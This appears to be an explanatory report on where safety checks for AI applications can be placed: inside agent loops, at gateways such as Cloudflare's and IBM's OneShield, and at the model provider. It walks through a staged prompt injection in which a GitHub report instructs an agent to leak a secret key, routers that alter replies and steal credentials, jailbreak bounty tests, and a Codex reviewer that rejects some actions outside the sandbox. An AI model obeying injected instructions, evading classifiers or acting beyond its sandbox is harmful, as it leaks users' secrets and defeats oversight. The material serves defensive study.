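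OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT rule for teenagers: parents can't read their teenager's conversations by default, but OpenAI may notify them if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. OpenAI can apply this rule because it runs ChatGPT and its user accounts. When another company builds an application on OpenAI's models, OpenAI depends on that company to tell users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code unique to each user that hides their name and email address. Developers don't have to send it, and it doesn't reveal whether the user is a pharmacist or a child.

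The application's information can also be wrong. Children give false ages when they sign up, and staff on a busy ward may share a login. If a user types "I am a doctor", the application has no more evidence for the claim than the model does. A rule based on roles is only as reliable as the procedure for assigning them, such as a hospital checking a professional register before it opens an account.

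### Stopping an action

A check on a chatbot's finished reply can withhold harmful text, but an agent may already have deleted a file or paid a bill by the time it writes its reply.

The application, not the model, carries out these actions. It sends the model the user's request, the standing instructions and the history. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, with the details the tool needs. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer. To stop an action, a check therefore has to run after the model requests a tool and before the application runs it, as a Claude Code hook can.

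Matsuzaki stages an attack in *Securing AI agents* to compare checks at different points in this loop. The article is for Datadog, which sells one of the two products compared. In the attack, a user asks an agent to summarise a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report contains a hidden instruction to fetch a secret key and include it in the reply. The agent has one tool that reads such reports and another that returns a dummy key.

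When developers run the loop themselves, they can check at four points. Datadog's product, AI Guard, gave these results:

| When the check runs | What it examined | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first model call | The user's request | Safe |
| Before a tool runs | The call to read the report | Safe |
| Before a tool runs | The call to fetch the key | Attempted data theft |
| After a tool returns | The text of the report | Prompt injection |
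| After a tool returns | The key | Sensitive data and prompt injection |
| Before the reply reaches the user | The final answer | Data theft and an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards |

Each check took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and the six together took more than 10. An agent that works through dozens of steps would slow noticeably.

With Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon runs the agent loop and developers supply the code that carries out each tool call. Developers can put a check in that code, but according to Matsuzaki the code receives only the details of the current call, not the conversation. Those details are enough to enforce a rule such as a fixed payment limit. But whether fetching a key is legitimate or theft can depend on the conversation, and the code has no record that this user asked only for a summary. Datadog therefore checked what the tools returned, and Amazon's guardrail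 detected the key on its way back to the model.

The test shows what information each check had. Only the loop that the developers controlled let them compare a tool call with the whole conversation before running it. The test does not establish that four checks are much better than one. Datadog tried only one simple attack, and turned off blocking in both set-ups to follow it to the end. Datadog says either set-up would have prevented the leak with blocking on.

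### A separate check for OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, take many more kinds of action. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that they can schedule meetings, arrange travel and write code. Each has its own computer in the cloud and can keep working while its user is away. According to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a dot uses read-only tools when it looks for ways to help in the background. This limits what it can do, and nobody has to judge its intentions. One dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

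OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that let users set their preferences, and a separate check before dots act. OpenAI relied more on the agent itself when it introduced Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser. Futurism quotes OpenAI's announcement that Operator should ask for approval before a significant step such as placing an order. An agent that fails to recognise a step as significant will not ask, but a separate check can still intervene.

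Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a check of this kind. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews any action outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex may work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After four of the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

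Codex would have interrupted its user 720 times if a person had needed to approve every step outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues point out that users who tire of such requests switch to a mode with no enforced limits, which leaves them worse off than an imperfect automatic reviewer would. But we can't tell from the sample how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused. The researchers claim only that the reviewer catches "many" of the actions people would want to stop.

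### Gaps between applications

Because these checks depend on the application, each development team has to build its own. SCC DigitalHub warns that this leads to duplicated work and inconsistent rules. Small choices in the code also matter. In Matsuzaki's sample code for Bedrock, if the check itself fails, the function blocks the text when blocking is on but reports a clean result when it is only monitoring. If the developer has not entered the guardrail's ID, the text goes through unchecked in both modes. Another team might handle these faults differently, so a hospital with a dozen AI tools could easily end up with inconsistent protection across them.

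One remedy is a shared service that every application calls before and after it uses the model. One team can then maintain the rules, and the company only needs to load a large classifier once. But developers still have to remember to call the service, which is one reason some companies apply a single policy at a gateway.

Anyone who can call the model directly skips the application's checks. Applications usually identify themselves to a provider with an API key, a secret code that also determines who pays. A pharmacist who obtained the hospital's key could send prompts from a short script, and the tool would never look up her role or compare the answer with the guideline. Developers can make this harder by keeping the key on their server instead of in software that users download, but they can still remove any check they wrote.

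The child with the maths tutor doesn't need a key. She can ask a general chatbot in the next tab.

### Grok on X and elsewhere

A scandal in January 2026 showed how much the application people use to reach a model can matter. Grok is a chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which owned the social network X at the time. Users had been replying to photos of women on X with requests for Grok to undress them, and Grok's account posted the faked images publicly. *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, citing reports of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children.

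On 9 January Grok began telling users who asked for pictures in replies on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Free users could still edit photos with a button on X and in the separate Grok app and website. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis, even for subscribers. Within days, Guardian reporters used the standalone version of Grok to turn photos of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and posted the results on X.

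Limiting the feature to subscribers made users easier to identify but did not involve judging the pictures. This fits X's position at the time, which put the responsibility on the user. In a statement quoted by Indonesia Tribune, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The ban on revealing edits addressed the pictures themselves, but only where X applied it.

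IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on xAI's Grok platform after the January measures. This is evidence of poor moderation, but it doesn't prove that Grok was still making such images, since some could have been old. In October, Ofcom (2026) published another update on its own investigation.

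X had context that a filter on the model alone would lack, such as whether the person asking for an edit had posted the photo. That would help to distinguish a woman retouching her own holiday picture from a stranger editing it to undress her. But a faked picture does the same harm whether someone makes it on X or in the Grok app, so a rule that protects the woman has to apply in both. xAI could do that because it controlled the model and both applications. A company that only rents a model can set rules for its own application, but not for other applications that use the model.

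## What does a company gain and risk by filtering at a gateway?

A company can set one rule for all of its AI applications by sending their traffic through a gateway. A hospital with a dozen AI tools, for example, could write its rule about patient names once. The risk is that one system reads every prompt and usually holds the API keys for every model.

### A request's path through Cloudflare

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, sells a gateway called AI Gateway. Developers set their application to send requests to Cloudflare's address instead of that of a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

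The gateway first identifies the application by its Cloudflare token, and can then attach a provider key that the company has stored there. Some gateways skip this check. Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Cloudflare's announcements, reports that new gateways have had to authenticate callers since 3 November 2026, while older ones may continue without authentication. A stranger who learns the address of a gateway that doesn't authenticate callers may be able to send prompts through it.

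Next, the gateway checks the prompt. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* gives the example of a user who asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data undetected. The gateway sends the prompt to Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier with 8 billion parameters that runs on Cloudflare's servers. Llama Guard marks it unsafe under "Non-Violent Crimes". The customer has set that category to "block", so the gateway returns an error, and OpenAI neither receives the prompt nor charges for it. If the category were set to "flag", the gateway would log the result and still forward the prompt.

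If the prompt passes, the gateway forwards it and checks the model's reply the same way. Each check includes the ID of the original request, so an investigator can later match a result to the text that caused it.

According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the gateway checks for thirteen kinds of harm with Llama Guard and for prompt injection with a smaller model. Llama Guard supports eight languages. It typically adds about 500 milliseconds to a request, and more for long texts, which the gateway splits into pieces. Cloudflare's *Changelog* for October 2026 introduces Clef, a pair of faster classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In Cloudflare's own benchmarks, the larger model took a median of 209.3 milliseconds and the smaller one 38.8. Cloudflare suggests that agents could consult them before using a tool.

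A gateway can redact text as well as block or flag it. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, the manual for a competing product, describes a rule that replaces a US social security number with the word "REDACTED" and lets the rest of the prompt through. Rules that rewrite a prompt run before the model receives it. Rules that only pass or reject a prompt can run while the model is working on it, and the gateway cancels the request if the prompt fails a check. This saves the user time, but it is a poor way to protect a confidential contract because the provider has already received the text. Kong's *AI Lakera Guard Policy*, a plug-in for another gateway, holds the whole request until the inspection is finished.

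Many applications stream replies, showing the text as the model writes it, so the gateway doesn't have the full reply to check when the first words arrive. TrueFoundry's gateway skips output checks on streamed replies. Cloudflare's gateway has two kinds of address. At one, it logs the result of its check but releases the reply regardless. At the other, it waits for the full text and sends it all at once. LangWatch's gateway checks each piece of visible text and cuts the connection when a piece fails, but by then the user has read the earlier pieces. It may also miss a password split across two pieces.

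### IBM's OneShield

Most public information about gateways comes from companies that sell them. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that IBM built and has used itself since late 2023. The system screens exchanges with all the models on IBM's internal platform for AI development, typically thousands of requests a day.

A program called the orchestrator sends each text it receives to a set of detectors that run in parallel. Some classify the text, for example as health advice or a reference to self-harm. Others pick out personal data or compare the text with documents that IBM or its clients want to protect. Once all the detectors have finished, the orchestrator passes their findings to a policy manager, which lets the text through, masks parts of it or blocks it.

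The policy manager, rather than the detectors, decides what to block, so it can combine their results. It might allow a sentence that names a person and another that is mildly rude, but block one that directs hateful language at a named person. IBM can also apply European privacy rules to one group of users and Californian rules to another without retraining any detector.

The slowest detector, which looks for personal data, took an average of 0.521 milliseconds on prompts of up to 150 tokens (roughly 110 words), and the time rises in proportion to length. That is about a thousandth of the delay Cloudflare reports for Llama Guard, but Llama Guard classifies text by its meaning, while IBM's detector combines fixed patterns with lightweight classifiers to find things like phone numbers.

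IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat also ran OneShield on InstructLab, an open project in which volunteers submit material for training language models. The detectors flagged possible violations of the project's code of conduct, and a team of about ten people reviewed them. The team confirmed violations in 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions.

The self-harm detector was 96.6% accurate on IBM's test data. On the InstructLab submissions it missed no cases, but only 30% to 38% of its flags were right, depending on the part of the submission. In the background passages, about 1.4 texts in every 1,000 concerned self-harm, and the detector wrongly flagged another 2.4. When real cases are this rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the false-alarm rate is very low. InstructLab's reviewers could dismiss a false alarm, but a gateway that blocks automatically would refuse the user's request.

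### One policy and one log

Liao's main argument for a gateway is consistency. Providers build different safeguards into their models, depending on their views of risk and on local law, so a company that uses several models gets uneven protection. A gateway can apply the same check to all of them, and the check stays in place when the company changes models. SCC DigitalHub adds that the company can change a rule without redeploying its applications. If the hospital's security staff find that the filter misses a new format of patient number, they can correct the rule for all twelve tools at once.

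TrueFoundry's gateway can apply different guardrails depending on the caller, the model and the tool an agent is trying to use. The hospital could therefore exempt its drug information tool from a filter on toxic doses.

A central policy also makes it harder for one team to switch off a rule. In TrueFoundry's system, developers can add guardrails to a single request, but the company's policies still run. Developers can still weaken the checks, though. An application that requests a streamed reply avoids the output checks, and an optional setting limits inspection to the latest message instead of the whole conversation. The gateway also removes the developer's standing instructions before passing the text to nearly all of its guardrails. A security team that wants a rule to hold everywhere has to control these options as well as the rule.

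A single log helps with accountability because investigators don't have to piece together an incident from a dozen applications' separate records. But a log of everything employees have typed can also be used for other purposes. IBM trained its self-harm detector partly on an internal log of more than 156 million records, including users' prompts and models' replies. In September 2026 Cloudflare expanded a feature that groups conversations by task, so customers can see what their users are doing with AI and where a cheaper model might be good enough. Employees who accept a log for investigating leaks may not expect their employer to use it to study their working habits.

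### When the check breaks

A classifier can crash, time out or become unreachable, and the gateway then has to handle a request that the classifier hasn't checked. TrueFoundry offers three settings for this case.

| Setting | If the check finds a violation | If the check fails to run | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Log it and let it through | Let it through | Trying out a new rule |
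| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let it through | Rules where an occasional miss does little harm |
| Enforce | Block | Block | Leaks and actions that nobody can undo |

TrueFoundry advises customers to start with "Audit", move to "Enforce But Ignore On Error" once the rule works as intended, and keep "Enforce" for strict compliance. It calls the middle setting the safest default, because a fault in the guardrail won't take the application down. LangWatch's gateway blocks requests when a guardrail fails, unless the customer opts out for a particular key. If Cloudflare's classifier doesn't respond, the gateway blocks the request if the customer has set any category to "block", and lets it through if they have only asked for flags.

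Suppose a company sends 100,000 requests a day and the check fails to run on one in 1,000. The gateway can let those 100 requests through unchecked (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). If one request in 1,000 breaks the rule and the failures occur at random, failing open lets through about one violation every ten days. For a filter on rude language, that is acceptable in order to keep the service working.

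However, if someone can make the check time out on purpose, perhaps with an enormous prompt, failing open lets them bypass it. Failing closed is better where someone has a motive to defeat the check, or where one miss does lasting damage. The employee who wants a summary of the contract can wait for the check to recover, but the company can't take back a leaked contract. A delay may matter more to the pharmacist with a poisoned patient, so the hospital might let the drug tool's profanity filter fail open but have its patient-name filter fail closed.

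According to the documentation for agentgateway, an open-source gateway, a guardrail in audit mode still calls its outside service, so it adds the same delay and cost as one that blocks.

If the gateway itself goes down, every application behind it loses access to its models, and none of the three settings helps. The company could give each application a spare provider key for emergencies, but developers could then use that key to bypass the gateway even when it is working.

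### Traffic that never reaches the gateway

SCC DigitalHub recommends a gateway for enforcement that nobody can bypass. This works only for requests that have no other route to a model. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot's website from a personal account bypasses the gateway, and so does a developer whose script calls the provider with a separate key.

Careful key management closes part of this gap. The company can store its provider keys only at the gateway and give each application a token that works only there, so the application can't call the model without going through the gateway. Old keys still accumulate, and since 6 November 2026 Cloudflare has shown customers when each stored key was last active and highlighted those idle for more than 90 days. Another setting rejects requests to outside providers made without the customer's own credentials, instead of charging them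 to an account that Cloudflare manages, so those models are used only through accounts the customer can inspect.

But these tools cover only the keys a company has given its gateway. If a developer creates another key in the company's account with the provider, an administrator has to look for it there. If the developer opens a personal account and pays by card, the company may never find out.

Network rules can catch some of the requests that bypass the gateway. A company can set its firewall so that only the gateway may connect to the addresses where providers accept requests from software. A script with a stray key then fails on the office network. Chatbot websites need a separate control, because employees reach them through a browser. Cloudflare's *Updates and announcements* describes one, a "prompt protection" feature in its network security service that lets companies see and control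 the prompts staff send to AI tools. These controls have no effect on an employee's phone with a mobile connection, or on a laptop at home that doesn't route its traffic through the company.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source program that many developers use to reach models from different providers, either as a library inside an application or as a gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software.

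LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its code before each release. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers used it to get the credentials to publish on PyPI. The attackers then uploaded the two versions directly, bypassing the project's normal release process. The malicious code searched the machine for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and sent them to a server that imitated a LiteLLM address. Datadog Security Labs attributes the attack to a wider campaign called TeamPCP and advises companies to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen.

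LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The download count fits the longer period better, because LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would produce only about 68,000 in 40 minutes. Downloads overstate the number of victims, though, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

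According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people noticed the attack because a bug in the malicious code made it copy itself endlessly until the machine crashed. That was luck, and a more careful attacker might have collected keys for much longer.

People who ran LiteLLM's official gateway image, which packages the program with everything it needs, were not affected. The image uses fixed versions of its components, so it did not pick up the new releases. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version. It recommends recording the exact version and a checksum of each component, and waiting a few days before installing a new release. Waiting gives researchers time to find malicious code, but it delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them.

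LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, hired Google's Mandiant security team and rebuilt the release process. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that they and an outside firm found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions. None of these accounts reports that the attackers read prompts. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, says the attacker compromised one package and "got the keys to everything". The same code could have stolen keys if planted in any popular package, but a gateway is an attractive place for it because the keys are all together.

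### Routers run by strangers

LiteLLM's developers and the companies that installed it were honest. Some people instead send their requests through a stranger's gateway, often called a router, because it sells or gives away access to many models through one account.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 such routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 from online shops, including sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into replies. Two routers did so selectively, which makes tests less likely to expose them. The researchers also planted Amazon cloud credentials as bait, and 17 routers touched them. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet after the researchers let it see the private key.

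These routers are a poor guide to the gateways that large companies buy, but the operator of any gateway that decrypts traffic can also read and change it. The danger is greatest with agents, because a coding agent may immediately run an altered command on the developer's computer, whereas a chatbot's user may notice an altered sentence in an answer. When Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured decoys, 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex passed through them, and 401 of those sessions were in a mode that lets the agent act without asking its user.

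A router's customer is unlikely to detect an altered reply, because no provider offers cryptographic proof that a reply arrived as the model wrote it. Liu and colleagues tried three customer-side defences: blocking risky actions, looking for unusual replies and keeping a permanent log. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can evade all three. The paper presents AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read the traffic passing through it.

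### Sealing the router

AEGIS assumes a malicious operator who controls the router's computer, can run any program on it and can observe all its network traffic. It also assumes that the model provider is honest and the hardware works as its manufacturer claims.

The design splits the router in two. It uses confidential computing to run the part that handles prompts and replies in an enclave, a section of the machine that the operator can't look into. Everything else, such as billing and choosing a provider account, stays on the operator's ordinary system, which never receives the text.

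Before the first request, a small program on the customer's computer fetches a hardware-signed statement from the enclave. The statement contains a fingerprint of the running code, which the program compares with the fingerprint of code the customer has already examined. If the fingerprints match, the program encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. Otherwise, it sends nothing. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged to one of a fixed list of provider addresses and returns the reply unchanged. The operator learns only the length and timing of the messages and other billing details.

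Xie and colleagues reproduced every kind of attack that Liu and colleagues had identified. All the attacks worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without an enclave, so the protection itself added 2.0. The total delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 for 4 megabytes. Calls to real models took about a second, so users would hardly notice the delay for ordinary text.

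The fingerprint proves which code is running, but the customer still has to judge whether that code is safe. The researchers kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this feasible. They planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, which is encouraging, but ten faults are a small test and a determined attacker might hide one better. AEGIS also doesn't disguise the length and timing of messages, and Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed parts of streamed replies from these alone.

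AEGIS also can't do what most companies buy a gateway to do. It never rewrites or logs content, so it can't mask an account number or leave a record for an investigator. A company could put a filter inside the enclave, but its customers or staff would then have much more code to examine. The relay and its supporting code come to 1,236 lines by one count, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source gateway that processes requests inside an enclave. A classifier like Llama Guard would add billions of parameters. The model provider also still receives the contract in readable form, even if the enclave hides it from the router's operator.

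## What can only the model provider do?

Prompts that pass every earlier check reach the model provider. The provider can examine the model's activations, decide which model answers and who may use it, and compare requests from thousands of customers. Providers use these powers mainly against misuse, which an application's developer may not want to stop.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, in which one technique works for nearly every question in a field. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

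*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers against such attacks. The researchers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. In their chemical weapons example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes both permitted and forbidden questions and answers, and other steps translate or paraphrase them, or disguise them with known jailbreaks.

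The researchers train two classifiers on this material. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the model once the score passes a threshold. The provider can therefore check replies while streaming them, whereas some gateways skip the output check. To cover a new danger, the researchers edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

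Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No submitted jailbreak got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was impractical as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

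A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It stopped more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version did not go through the prototype's long test by human attackers, so the results of that test and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

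The testers also found that the software around the classifiers was slow to act on their results, which can make even a good classifier much less useful. For part of the programme, the service kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

### Reading the model's activations

A classifier that reads only the reply can miss harm that is obvious when the reply is read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's pair of classifiers with one that reads the question and the reply together. Testers found the new classifier harder to fool, but it cost 50% more to run. The researchers then cut the cost with a probe, a short formula that scores the model's activations.

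For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for a constant, while σ maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

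One odd word can produce a high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so when an exchange starts innocently and turns harmful later, a simple training method would teach the probe to give the innocent opening a high score. To avoid this, the researchers give most weight to the tokens with the highest scores.

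In the finished system, the probe monitors all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and stops the reply if the combined score is too high. The probe and classifier together outperform either one alone, probably because they tend to make different mistakes.

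Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break this system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and recorded what it would have blocked.

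| System | Attacks by people | Added computation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Over 3,000 estimated hours | More than the later 2025 version | About 44% of traffic |
| Later 2025 version | Automated tests only | 23.7% of the model's own | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| 2026 system | 1,736 estimated hours | 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead | 0.05% of traffic |

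If the previous generation added 23.7%, the new system would add a little under 1%. The fall in refusals is smaller than it looks because the two papers used different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of requests. The 0.05% figure includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%.

The evidence that the new design resists attacks better is also weaker than it looks from the hours of testing. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% if attempts were independent. The new design is probably stronger, but luck could explain part of the difference. All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't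 show how well the method works against other misuse, such as fraud. Experts outside the bounty programme had also broken an intermediate version, with much effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that the best safeguards were holding out longer against expert attackers, though it had found ways past every system it tested.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

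Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. The two products differ in their guardrails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and for work on building rival frontier models.

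When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own applications, the software runs the request again on a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the usual substitute for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so a passage in an attached document can trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

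Developers who call the model from their own software have to turn this feature on. Otherwise the request stops, and they get a code that, according to Anthropic, identifies the classifier responsible. The code helps with accountability because developers can tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal.

Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive, so the provider can use a more sensitive classifier. A student with an innocent question about viruses gets an answer from a slightly less capable model instead of an error message. A gateway could also reroute requests, but it could not stop people from reaching the stronger model by another path. Rerouting depends on the weaker model being unable to do the dangerous part of the task, and Opus has its own safeguards in case it can.

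Early tests were encouraging. SC Media reports that participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks but no universal one. In Anthropic's own automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The attacking program had up to 400 turns and could backtrack and retry when blocked. Anthropic said most of the tasks were simple and unlike real hacking, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. In the system card, Anthropic calls the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

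A US government export directive forced Claude Fable 5 offline within three days of its launch, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). The directive was prompted by a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to its strongest models. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

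The dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and AI developers had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with its industry partners. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities that their existing tools lack, works on many kinds of task, takes little skill to use and is easy to discover. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because any security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

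### Vetted access for professionals

Security professionals often need the same help as criminals. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester's prompt may look exactly like a criminal's. Anthropic says that the two differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier can't determine this from the text, just as a filter that receives only a question about toxic doses can't tell whether a pharmacist or a child asked it.

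Providers can check a professional's identity in advance and relax the classifiers for that account. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In one example, a user asks for code that demonstrates a published vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refuses or the system flags the conversation. A vetted defender gets a working demonstration to run against a test server. If the defender then asks to try it on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group with stronger verification, will go ahead.

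Vetting makes approved accounts worth stealing, so from June 2026 OpenAI required individuals with the most permissive access to use phishing-resistant logins. It still blocked some requests from vetted defenders, such as those for help stealing passwords or deploying malware.

Anthropic runs a verification programme for security work and has introduced another for life scientists. For some models, it also adjusts safeguards without a formal application. Anthropic says its work on reducing false alarms in Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 includes considering "a range of account trust signals". Users who don't know which signals counted against them may find these decisions harder to challenge than a rejected application.

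Even when a provider vets users, it lacks information that the application can have. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the documentation for its later cyber models, warns developers that approval governs access to the model but doesn't define which systems a tester may attack. OpenAI may know that a penetration tester is genuine, but it normally doesn't know whether the server she is about to probe belongs to the hospital that hired her or to another hospital. The document tells developers to check each proposed action against the agreed scope before carrying it out, to ask a person when the case is unclear, and to block the action if no review is available.

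### Patterns across accounts and customers

An application has records of its own users, and a gateway has records of one organisation's traffic. The Frontier Model Forum warns that someone can split a harmful project among several accounts, and they can also split it among several applications. A person might ask a coding assistant for one piece of a malicious program, a general chatbot for another, and a translation tool for the message that tricks people into opening it. If all three applications use the same provider, only the provider can link the three requests.

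Providers already do this for accounts on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-written social media posts and led to a website of copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. A content filter would not flag a single post praising an institute, because the deception was in who was behind the posts and how they were connected. OpenAI says the campaign seems to have reached few people, so the case shows that a provider can detect coordination, but not that the ban prevented much harm.

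A provider can also search past traffic when someone reports a new weakness. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that after a researcher shared apparent examples of dangerous output from Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the text had not come from the model and that the rest was already public. Anthropic then reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous material past the safeguards. Outsiders can't repeat that review, because only Anthropic has the records.

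The provider has a much less clear view of individual users when requests arrive through another company's application. All of that company's users may share one API key, which makes it hard to separate a suspicious user from thousands of innocent ones. To address this, OpenAI asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request. With models that OpenAI rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the developer has not supplied identifiers. If the developer has supplied them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review.

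If a company has 10,000 programmers on one coding assistant, a single employee's experiments could stop everyone's work. Customers can appeal to OpenAI's support staff before the seven-day suspension ends, but a week is a long time for a business that relies on the model. OpenAI also acknowledges that its systems may flag legitimate security research, so the employee who triggers the suspension may have done nothing wrong.

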